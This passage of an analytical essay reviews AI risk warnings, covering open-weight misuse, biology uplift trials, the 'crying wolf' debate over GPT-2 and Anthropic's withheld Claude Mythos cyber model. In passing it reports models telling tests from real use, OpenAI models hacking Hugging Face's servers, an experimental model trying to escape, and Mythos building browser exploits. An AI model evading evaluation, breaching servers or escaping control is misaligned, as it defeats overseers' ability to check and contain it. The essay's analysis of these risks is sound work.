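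Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences look difficult. In their other example, using language models to find security flaws in software, they judged the added risk low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. This judgment assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that improving models will not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It applies to early 2024, and the researchers expected such findings to change as models improved.

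They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One was the study by Gopal and colleagues, which had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody can tell how much of the participants' progress came from the model. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that even if the information could be found elsewhere, a patient tutor makes a hard project look feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior".

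The reply is partly reasonable, because people do attempt more when a task seems easy. But it is a claim about how much people would be encouraged, which a study without a comparison group cannot measure. Kapoor and colleagues added that a study can be incomplete without being wrong.

The method, as its authors acknowledge, does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with misuse that nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline is also a problem. If developers compare each new open model with the open models already available, each release may add almost no risk, but after ten such releases people can download something far more dangerous than they could at the start.

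### Misuse traced to open weights

Sexual images are the clearest case of a warning that came true. Stability AI, a British company, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. A few weeks later The Verge ran a story headlined "Anyone can use this AI art generator — that's the risk". Users soon got around the filters, and pornography made with offshoots of the model spread online, some of it resembling real people who had not consented. When the senators wrote about LLaMA, they could cite this as something that had already happened.

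Among the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, Lakatos (2023) counted tens of millions of unique visitors to sites offering such images of real people and attributed the growth of these services to open models. Thiel and colleagues examined forums where people exchange images of child sexual abuse. Less than 1% of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated, but people had made most of that with Stable Diffusion models, and some had disabled the hidden marks that would have identified the images as synthetic. Kapoor and colleagues considered only this last study complete.

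The share below 1% was an early count of something that was growing fast. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 were. In 2025 the charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 in 2024. These totals aren't broken down by model, so they can't show how much of the increase came from open weights. Even a small number of images can do harm, because offenders can create new images of a child who has already suffered abuse, and police may spend time looking for a child who does not exist.

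Influence operations have also moved to open weights, though with less effect. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own models instead of relying on Western AI services. It had built them on Meta's Llama 3, without the usual safeguards, and had created at least 200 new sites since March. People had feared since 2019 that political propagandists would use language models this way. Llama 3 is a descendant of the LLaMA model that leaked, and because CopyCop ran its models itself, no AI company could ban it from using them.

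The effect of the open weights is harder to judge. Networks like CopyCop published fake stories in bulk before they had their own models, and operators who lost accounts at OpenAI could often open new ones. Evidence on influence operations in general suggests that most struggle to find readers, and a private copy of Llama doesn't solve that. Self-hosting mainly let CopyCop avoid interruption and monitoring, so the number of known operations using self-hosted models is a minimum.

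Machine-written spam became common, as Ladish predicted, but nobody has shown that the LLaMA leak caused it. The best-documented campaign of personalised spam, AkiraBot, ran on a closed OpenAI model. Its operators did not need LLaMA, because a request for a friendly message to a small business looks the same whether or not the sender is honest.

This also explains much of the difference between the harms. Open weights add most to a harm when a closed service would recognise the request and refuse it, and a request for a sexual picture of a named person is easy to recognise. They add less when the request looks innocent, as requests for advertising copy or political articles usually do.

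### What the US government concluded in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, did the study. It received 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security or public health, and measures their marginal risks.

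NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict the release of weights "at this time" but to keep the option. Meanwhile, it says, officials should collect evidence, decide in advance what level of risk would call for action, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access.

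Opponents of restrictions can say that the government looked for a reason to act and did not find one, while supporters can say that it refused to rule restrictions out. Waiting for proof could mean acting too late when weights are open because, as the agency itself noted, evidence of danger might appear only after a developer has built or released the dangerous model.

The agency recommended, in part, monitoring closed models and measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. While a gap remains, officials can study a dangerous ability in a model that its developer can still switch off, and decide what to do before open models catch up. The plan fails if they notice the danger but have no means of acting on it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that American and British government bodies regard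 restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

### Biological weapons: the trials and the tests

Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. The models then improved a great deal. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Researchers also set out to measure the difference between knowing the answer to a question and getting an experiment to work.

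*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They grew cells, assembled DNA and tried to produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. A random half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

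Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected about 27% with AI and 12% without. But about 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

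That range includes both no effect and more than a doubling. With nine finishers in total, the trial was too small to distinguish a useless assistant from a moderately useful one, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

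The advantage from AI is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on difficult biology questions and coding problems with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the chance of a right answer was about three and a half times as high with AI. On a virology test, the average score was 5% without AI and 28% with it.

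Many people explained the contrast by tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from hands-on practice. If that were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference, since a chatbot can't provide that practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the trial participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a catalogue before assembling them.

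The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so poor lab technique seemed to explain the other 44 failures. But many had requested several pieces to be safe, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four had used the wrong method. Of the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original figures (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes in their advice that 2026 models no longer make.

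This weakens the tacit knowledge explanation but does not refute it. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more capable people in the laboratory, in which case their 41% success rate is higher than the rest would have achieved with good advice. More than half of the 29 failed despite choosing correctly. A 2026 model can answer an old question correctly, but it has not yet guided a novice through eight weeks of work. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that future trials could find a greater benefit, and repeating the trial would test this.

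Their organisation, SecureBio, has a position in this debate, since Gopal and some others behind the 2023 warning also worked there. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so officials should not count on inexperience to protect the public. If they are right, a complicated trial like Hong's may underestimate the danger, because an attacker could choose an easier task than the researchers did. They base the argument on about 60 years of combined experience, not on an experiment.

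AI companies have become more cautious as their models have improved. *BioTIER* (2026) summarises how they rated their models in the first half of the year. Anthropic based its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8 on evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, though not help experts create new ones. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, though the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had reached the level that triggers an alert. The companies judged their own products on different scales, and all of these models are closed.

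The most detailed figures on open weights date from August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

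By these scores, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing to what DeepSeek and Kimi already offered, and OpenAI could defend the release on that ground. But the open models together had added a great deal to what people could download two years earlier. Hong and colleagues' trial offers some reassurance about all of them. It found that closed models from the same summer gave people little practical help, and open models that scored about the same would probably have given no more.

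That reassurance does not extend to the open models of late 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, which is the comparison Kapoor and colleagues proposed. It adds that testing before release is getting harder because the leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

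The prediction by Gopal and colleagues remains unresolved. They were right that outsiders can remove the safeguards from published weights and that models would become much better at biology. Nobody has shown whether an open model gives an untrained person a real ability to make a weapon, and there is no public case of such an attack that would settle the question.

The closest thing to real-world evidence comes from Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, which describes five cases, disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude, a closed model, for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

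## 2023 to 2025: how the two episodes became an argument against later warnings

On 22 March 2023, less than three weeks after LLaMA leaked, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers, technologists and public figures soon signed, though some of the names were fake. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, somebody had added the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause.

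The 2019 dispute was about what one company should publish. Now people wanted every leading laboratory to stop, and governments were drafting laws, so those who thought the warnings exaggerated had more reason to object. The best-known objectors mostly argued from the general record rather than the wording of OpenAI's 2019 announcement. They said people had been able to download language models for years and no disaster had followed. GPT-2 and LLaMA were the obvious examples, even when speakers didn't name them.

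### The record of harmless models

LeCun made this argument in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview with TIME. He was asked about a Stanford researcher who had compared giving away Meta's models to making a grenade available in a grocery store. LeCun replied that open models had been around for several years and that nobody had seen "a massive use" of them for disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of lethal pathogens. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the leak in The Batch, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar argument. It said that two earlier open models, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, had "so far" done much more good than harm.

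LeCun described the record of text models correctly, but that record supports only part of his conclusion. GPT-2, which wrote about fires burning under water, could not have helped anyone design a pathogen, so the lack of major harm in the years after its release is no evidence about that danger. His list also left out nonconsensual sexual images, which people were already making with open image models when he gave the interview.

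A researcher of artificial general intelligence offered another version in The Conversation in May 2023, the day after news broke that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The researcher and many others had written papers on GPT-3's abilities in 2020 and 2021, "and the world carried on as always". But the researcher added that ChatGPT, which had many of the same abilities, had an incredible impact on society because anybody could open it in a browser. So the muted reaction in 2020 and 2021 showed mainly that few people could easily use GPT-3.

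Ng and LeCun discussed the pause letter in a public conversation in April 2023. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng calls warnings that AI could escape and overpower people "another type of hype", as harmful as the inflated promises they had both spent years criticising. He later told senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped".

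When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun distinguished real harm from potential and imagined harm. He said that if a small trial of a product caused real harm, its developer should stop deploying it, but nobody should stop the research. Ng added that governments cannot shut off a pathogen once it has escaped but can make a company shut down its servers.

That is a good defence of waiting for evidence for ChatGPT. It fails for LLaMA, which people had already been copying from one another for a month, and LeCun was the best-known advocate of open models. Ng also thought it implausible that an AI would escape human control "for decades or maybe centuries". He meant a system that outwits billions of people, which has not happened, but OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face's servers only three years later.

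### Who gains from alarm

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, focused more on the motives of the people giving the warnings. In June 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and that he had published a manifesto to counter it. Less than two weeks later, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) reported that he was calling some of the companies that wanted regulation "bootleggers". The word comes from a standard story about Prohibition, in which religious campaigners sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and smugglers supported the ban because they profited from it. Andreessen therefore accepted that some of the people asking for rules meant what they said.

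Another theory is that fear of AI helps sell it. In *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), the columnist Brian Merchant noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he was "a little bit scared" of a technology he was trying to sell as widely as possible. Merchant concluded that apocalyptic talk served the company's marketing.

These are different accusations. A company using fear as advertising would warn loudly and keep selling, as OpenAI did in 2023. A company using fear to keep out competitors would ask for rules that small firms can't afford to follow. The article in The Conversation has some evidence for the second accusation, since Altman had suggested that the US government license developers it trusted. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, called licences "a kinda moat". But by 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was arguing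 against licences, even though they would have protected his company.

The critics also had interests at stake. Licensing would have burdened the kind of startups that Andreessen's firm invests in. LeCun told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

### Criti-hype and present harms

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in a February 2021 post, *You're Doing It Wrong*. The paper *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype about the technology it criticises. Vinsel was criticising critics of technology. People later applied the word to warnings from the companies that sell it.

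*To Be, Or Not To Be?* uses emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read feelings from faces or voices, to show how criti-hype can produce bad law. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that it would help governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law written to prevent that would not help a job applicant whom the software had misjudged. The paper calls the senator's fear a "wishful worry" and the applicant's problem an "actual agony", terms it takes from Brock (2019). Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act had a similar fault, because they focused on mass emotional manipulation until campaigners got the drafters to focus on the harms people were actually suffering.

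Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who had answered the first warnings about LLaMA, made the same accusation against the pause letter. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they objected that the letter relied on OpenAI's own claims about GPT-4, which were based on exams designed for people. They contrasted each of the letter's fears with a problem they thought already existed.

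| What the letter warned of | What Kapoor and Narayanan thought was already happening | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flooding the public with propaganda | People relying on chatbots that state falsehoods fluently | The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 articles and later found errors in 41 |
| Machines taking all the jobs | AI companies gaining power over workers | People who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
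| Loss of control of civilisation | Security holes in products already on sale | Users had got almost every chatbot to leak confidential details |

Kapoor and Narayanan cited LLaMA to argue that nobody could contain models that were so easy to copy, not to show that a warning had been false. A four-gigabyte version of LLaMA ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They also repeated that people had not made prominent use of open models for disinformation, which was true in March 2023.

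Several other critics of the letter wanted more attention paid to present harms. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential paper about the risks of language models, replied that the harms were real and already happening. An essay in the journal Umbau, *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, applied Vinsel's word to the letter. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. People had warned about deepfake pornography when Stable Diffusion's weights came out, so a harm that one person calls speculative can appear on another's list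 of present harms a year later.

LeCun also liked the term "criti-hype", and in a February post he recommended Vinsel's article and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" (LeCun, 2023). He and Andreessen wanted governments to leave AI research alone, though LeCun accepted rules for products. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted product safety law, consumer protection and perhaps a tax on AI companies to support artists. In November 2023, the writer Cory Doctorow argued in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight* that people who feared AI and "effective accelerationists", who wanted to build it as fast as possible, shared a foolish premise about its power.

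The two camps also make opposite predictions about how alarm affects policy. Andreessen thought it would lead governments to regulate too much. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that it draws attention and money away from urgent problems and strengthens calls for unregulated progress. Both effects are possible in different countries or at different times, but neither side measured them. The history of the EU's drafts gives each side a little support. A speculative fear did misdirect a law for a while, and campaigners then redirected the law without having to dispel the fear.

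An accusation of criti-hype also goes out of date, because it depends on the technology being weaker than the accused critic supposes, and AI has advanced since 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warned that personal assistants built on language models "could" spread worms across the internet, which was also a speculative harm and a sensible thing to warn about.

### What believing the warnings would cost

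Some opponents of restrictions made an argument that didn't depend on the warnings being false. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) in March 2024, LeCun said that the concentration of power in closed AI systems worried him more than anything else. If people accepted that AI had to stay "under lock and key" for safety, he argued, a few companies would control everything the public read and saw. This argument works even if open models do some harm, as long as a monopoly would do more.

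Daniel Jeffries, who used to work for the software company Red Hat, compared the warnings to ones he had heard about Linux, the free operating system. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he wrote that system administrators used to tell him that only proprietary systems were safe and that Linux was a dangerous free-for-all. Linux went on to succeed. But those administrators feared that Linux would fail its users, whereas the main fear about open models is that they will work well for people who want to hurt others.

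*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by Jeremy Howard's group, fast.ai, argues against a proposal to regulate the most capable models, but its defence of openness starts with the admission that nobody knows what might be possible. In 2019, Howard had worried about leaving fewer people able to build defences. The essay develops that worry into a general case for letting society defend itself.

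Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, did not have to rely on old false alarms. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known sceptics about language models, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that Li had misunderstood the bill and offered no real alternative. His position shows that a person can doubt the technology's abilities and still want the rules.

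The claim that false warnings use up trust came from Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024. Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the panel, said people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

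### Clark's verdict on his own warning

In June 2024 Clark revisited the announcement he had helped write, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He recalled that people had seen the staged release as "weird marketing for a trinket", an insult to academic norms, or the work of young people who did not understand the world. He wrote that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly with much better systems, far later and with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was churning out low-grade text to make money online, which the announcement had not listed.

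Clark also wrote that in 2019 he and his colleagues had seen the harms as "imminent and significant". The announcement gave no date for any of the misuses, so his account is useful evidence of what they believed. It makes the warning look worse than its text does, because they turned out to be wrong that harm was imminent. It also makes the warning look more sincere, though Clark wrote it five years later and had a reputation to protect.

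He wrote that the team made the mistake because it had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, and so had imagined an abuser with OpenAI's skills and money. He added that very few such organisations exist, even among intelligence agencies. Abuse became common only when tools such as ChatGPT and simple programs for running Stable Diffusion let unskilled people use the technology. OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 fits this explanation, since the people who discussed misuse on forums barely understood how the model worked.

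Clark thought he and his colleagues should have run more experiments. They had compared generated news articles with real ones, but had no evidence for the claim that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others. He also suspected that the slow release had provoked people into copying the model to prove OpenAI wrong. He was only partly right, because the teams behind Grover and OpenGPT-2 built their models because they couldn't get proper access to GPT-2.

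His argument about control rests on the falling cost of training. He estimated that GPT-2 had cost perhaps $50,000 to train and that an equivalent cost $250 in 2024, then doubled both figures to be safe. The cost had fallen about 200 times in five years, and he concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes cheap so fast. This argument is convincing for any fixed level of ability over a period of years, but it doesn't show that a delay of months is useless at the frontier, where few organisations can afford to copy a leading model.

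Clark had also changed his mind about policy. He wrote that governments rarely give back power, so people should be very careful about handing it over. He was uneasy about licences for AI developers, a worldwide halt, obstacles to releasing large open models and new agencies to enforce compliance. He was worried by the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He told people who fear that AI will destroy humanity that their proposals were creating an army of opponents. Willison highlighted this passage because Clark had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models.

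Critics of AI warnings can quote all of this, and it is probably the most thorough concession anyone involved in the GPT-2 decision has made. But Clark still expected forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology to come true eventually. He wrote that if AI kept improving as he expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", and that doing so would have downsides. He asked whether people like him were repeating the mistakes of 2019 in their confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3, and left the question open.

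### "Outsized caution"

In March 2025 OpenAI gave its own account of why it had withheld GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, will arrive. OpenAI said it used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump, and they would learn about safety by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI called "the approach we took for GPT‑2".

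OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. It held that a company learns how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the document but objected strongly to the passage on GPT-2. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each. He also wrote that none of the decision depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

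The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI's announcement gave misuse by people as the reason and did not mention a leap. Clark recalled that the team looked at GPT-2 and saw the successors that anyone could build by scaling it up, which describes steady progress. OpenAI's account is right that part of the caution was practice, as both Clark and Cameron, one of Shevlane's interviewees, acknowledged. But people can rehearse for more powerful systems without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

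Brundage worried more about what the passage would justify. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Without that evidence, he wrote, a company would just keep shipping, a mentality he called very dangerous for advanced AI. He wondered what OpenAI hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way".

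The document as a whole does not demand proof of imminent danger. OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to prepare for harms not yet seen in the real world. It said that it might limit some future systems to trusted users or keep them in secure settings. But a company under pressure to release a product will find the GPT-2 passage easier to remember, because it tells a story.

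Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, accepted that GPT-2 had turned out harmless but disagreed about the lesson. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he wrote that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He argued that critics in 2019 had demanded the immediate release of a model with new abilities when nobody understood what the effect would be. The effect turned out to be "nothing", but somebody had to find that out. He quotes OpenAI's sentence as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", which is a little harsher than "outsized" and suggests that OpenAI softened its wording after publication.

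Mowshowitz overstates the case when he says that OpenAI had tested GPT-2 while still able to turn it off. OpenAI published weights at every stage and could not recall them, so it could only withhold the next stage. His general distinction is sound, though, since a company can reasonably be bolder with a model that stays on its own servers than with one whose weights it publishes.

He also thought that iterative deployment makes sense only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop. He argued that because AI was improving exponentially, people who judge by the effects they can already see and insist on never acting too early will act too late. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that gradual release works best when each version differs little from the last, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's future systems would change that gradually.

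Marcus told Nolan that the document felt like "marketing" and was "a way to hype AGI". In 2019 researchers had suspected OpenAI of hyping GPT-2 by withholding it, and six years later Marcus made a similar accusation when the company explained that it had been too cautious. If both the warning and the retreat from it count as marketing, the accusation is little help in judging whether either was true.

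### A search for failed predictions

In January 2025 a supporter of AI safety work, who said at the outset that the crying-wolf argument seemed "fairly weak", looked for specific predictions of AI disaster that had failed. The writer first checked five published accusations of false alarm, including one by Jeffries and one by Roose, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had since proved false. The writer then asked on Twitter for examples.

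Nobody supplied an example. That is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer acknowledged that most of their followers were on the same side. The check of the published accusations is better evidence, because a critic who knew of a failed prediction would have had good reason to mention it.

The standard was also strict, because only a specific prediction could count as a failure. Howard's 2019 warning that generated text could drown out all other speech would not count, because it had no date. The result could mean that safety advocates forecast well, or that they seldom make predictions specific enough to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, has repeatedly refused to say when, and the writer could not decide whether this was to his credit or an enormous evasion. Geoffrey Hinton did give a range,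 saying in 2023 that AI would be smarter than people in five to twenty years, so nobody can call that prediction false before 2043.

The search did find proposals that looked bad in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if the models' goals conflicted badly with people's. It wanted their developers to accept outside audits and strict security, and to stop work on or withdraw any model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already published a model above the lower limit, the largest Llama 2. Someone also accused the protest group StopAI of claiming that any model above 10²³ operations risked human extinction, and of demanding that developers delete all such models. The writer could not confirm this but found it believable, and asked critics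 not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

The writer's main defence was that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster. That is true, since people fit smoke alarms without expecting a fire, but anyone who proposes a costly rule is still assuming that the disaster has some minimum probability. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster is worth having only if the chance of the disaster is at least 1%. If the rule would only halve that chance, the minimum rises to 2%.

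Supporting a stricter rule requires believing in a greater danger. An audit is a small burden, so somebody can support one while thinking disaster very unlikely. The Future Society's condition for withdrawal would in practice have covered nearly every model in its class, because nobody can prove any large model absolutely trustworthy, and only a substantial danger could justify that. A demand to delete all such models implies a still greater danger. If the models then prove harmless, that is evidence against the judgement behind the proposal, even though nobody predicted a disaster.

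The writer thought the accusations about GPT-2 were the easiest to answer, arguing that OpenAI had worried about misinformation and other low-level misuse and had sensibly paused to study it. This rebuts the claim that OpenAI predicted the end of the world, but it doesn't address Clark's admission that he and his colleagues expected the misuse to come sooner and matter more than it did.

Commenters on the search thought its definition of crying wolf was too narrow. One complained that a popular Twitter account that posts alarming messages about AI had implied that researchers caught a model trying to escape in the real world, when they had set up the situation as an experiment. Another replied that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. A third said that readers can conclude a writer is crying wolf from what the writer leaves out, even if every sentence is true. The person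 who ran the search conceded that the definition might be "too pedantic".

Another commenter, who put the chance of doom at about 90%, objected to the writer's advice that advocates stress their uncertainty. The commenter thought careful hedging would never produce urgent political action and was willing to lose credibility if the worst did not happen.

The writer, who sides with the AI safety community, wrote that it will be fair to say the community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most. That deadline falls in January 2035.

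## 2026: Claude Mythos and the return of the GPT-2 comparison

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Others made the same comparison within days, mostly to argue that the warning was a publicity stunt. Anthropic's warning is easier to check than OpenAI's 2019 warning because Anthropic based it on flaws the model had already found in widely used software, and outsiders could examine some of them.

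### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

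Anthropic warned that AI could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". A vulnerability is a software mistake that lets an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control, an exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is the repair. Few people have the skill to find vulnerabilities and build exploits, and Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at both. It also wrote that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely.

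Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They worked on Anthropic's red team, which looks for ways its models could do harm. They gave Mythos Preview a program's code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability, then left it to work alone. They reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

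Their most quoted result comes from a test of how often Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, and Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had since repaired them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A footnote adds that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain a successful attack, and its other extra defences. The figure also counts successful attempts, not separate flaws. Mythos Preview was therefore far better at one difficult step, but Anthropic did not have 181 ways into a Firefox user's computer. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later gave this skill as one of the main reasons for restricting the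 model.

Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the vulnerabilities, because more than 99% had no patch yet. For some of the others, they published hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases a document, people can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not that its contents are correct.

They expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, since a company can use the same models to find bugs in its own programs before shipping them. But they worried that in the short term attackers could have the advantage "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

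Before offering models of this class to everyone, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on an Opus model that posed less risk, and it promised a public report on the project within 90 days. It did not say how well the safeguards had to work or who would decide whether they worked well enough.

### The answers beside GPT-2's

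| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Fake news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing | More frequent and destructive cyberattacks |
| Done by whom? | "Malicious actors", some of them political | Criminals and hostile states |
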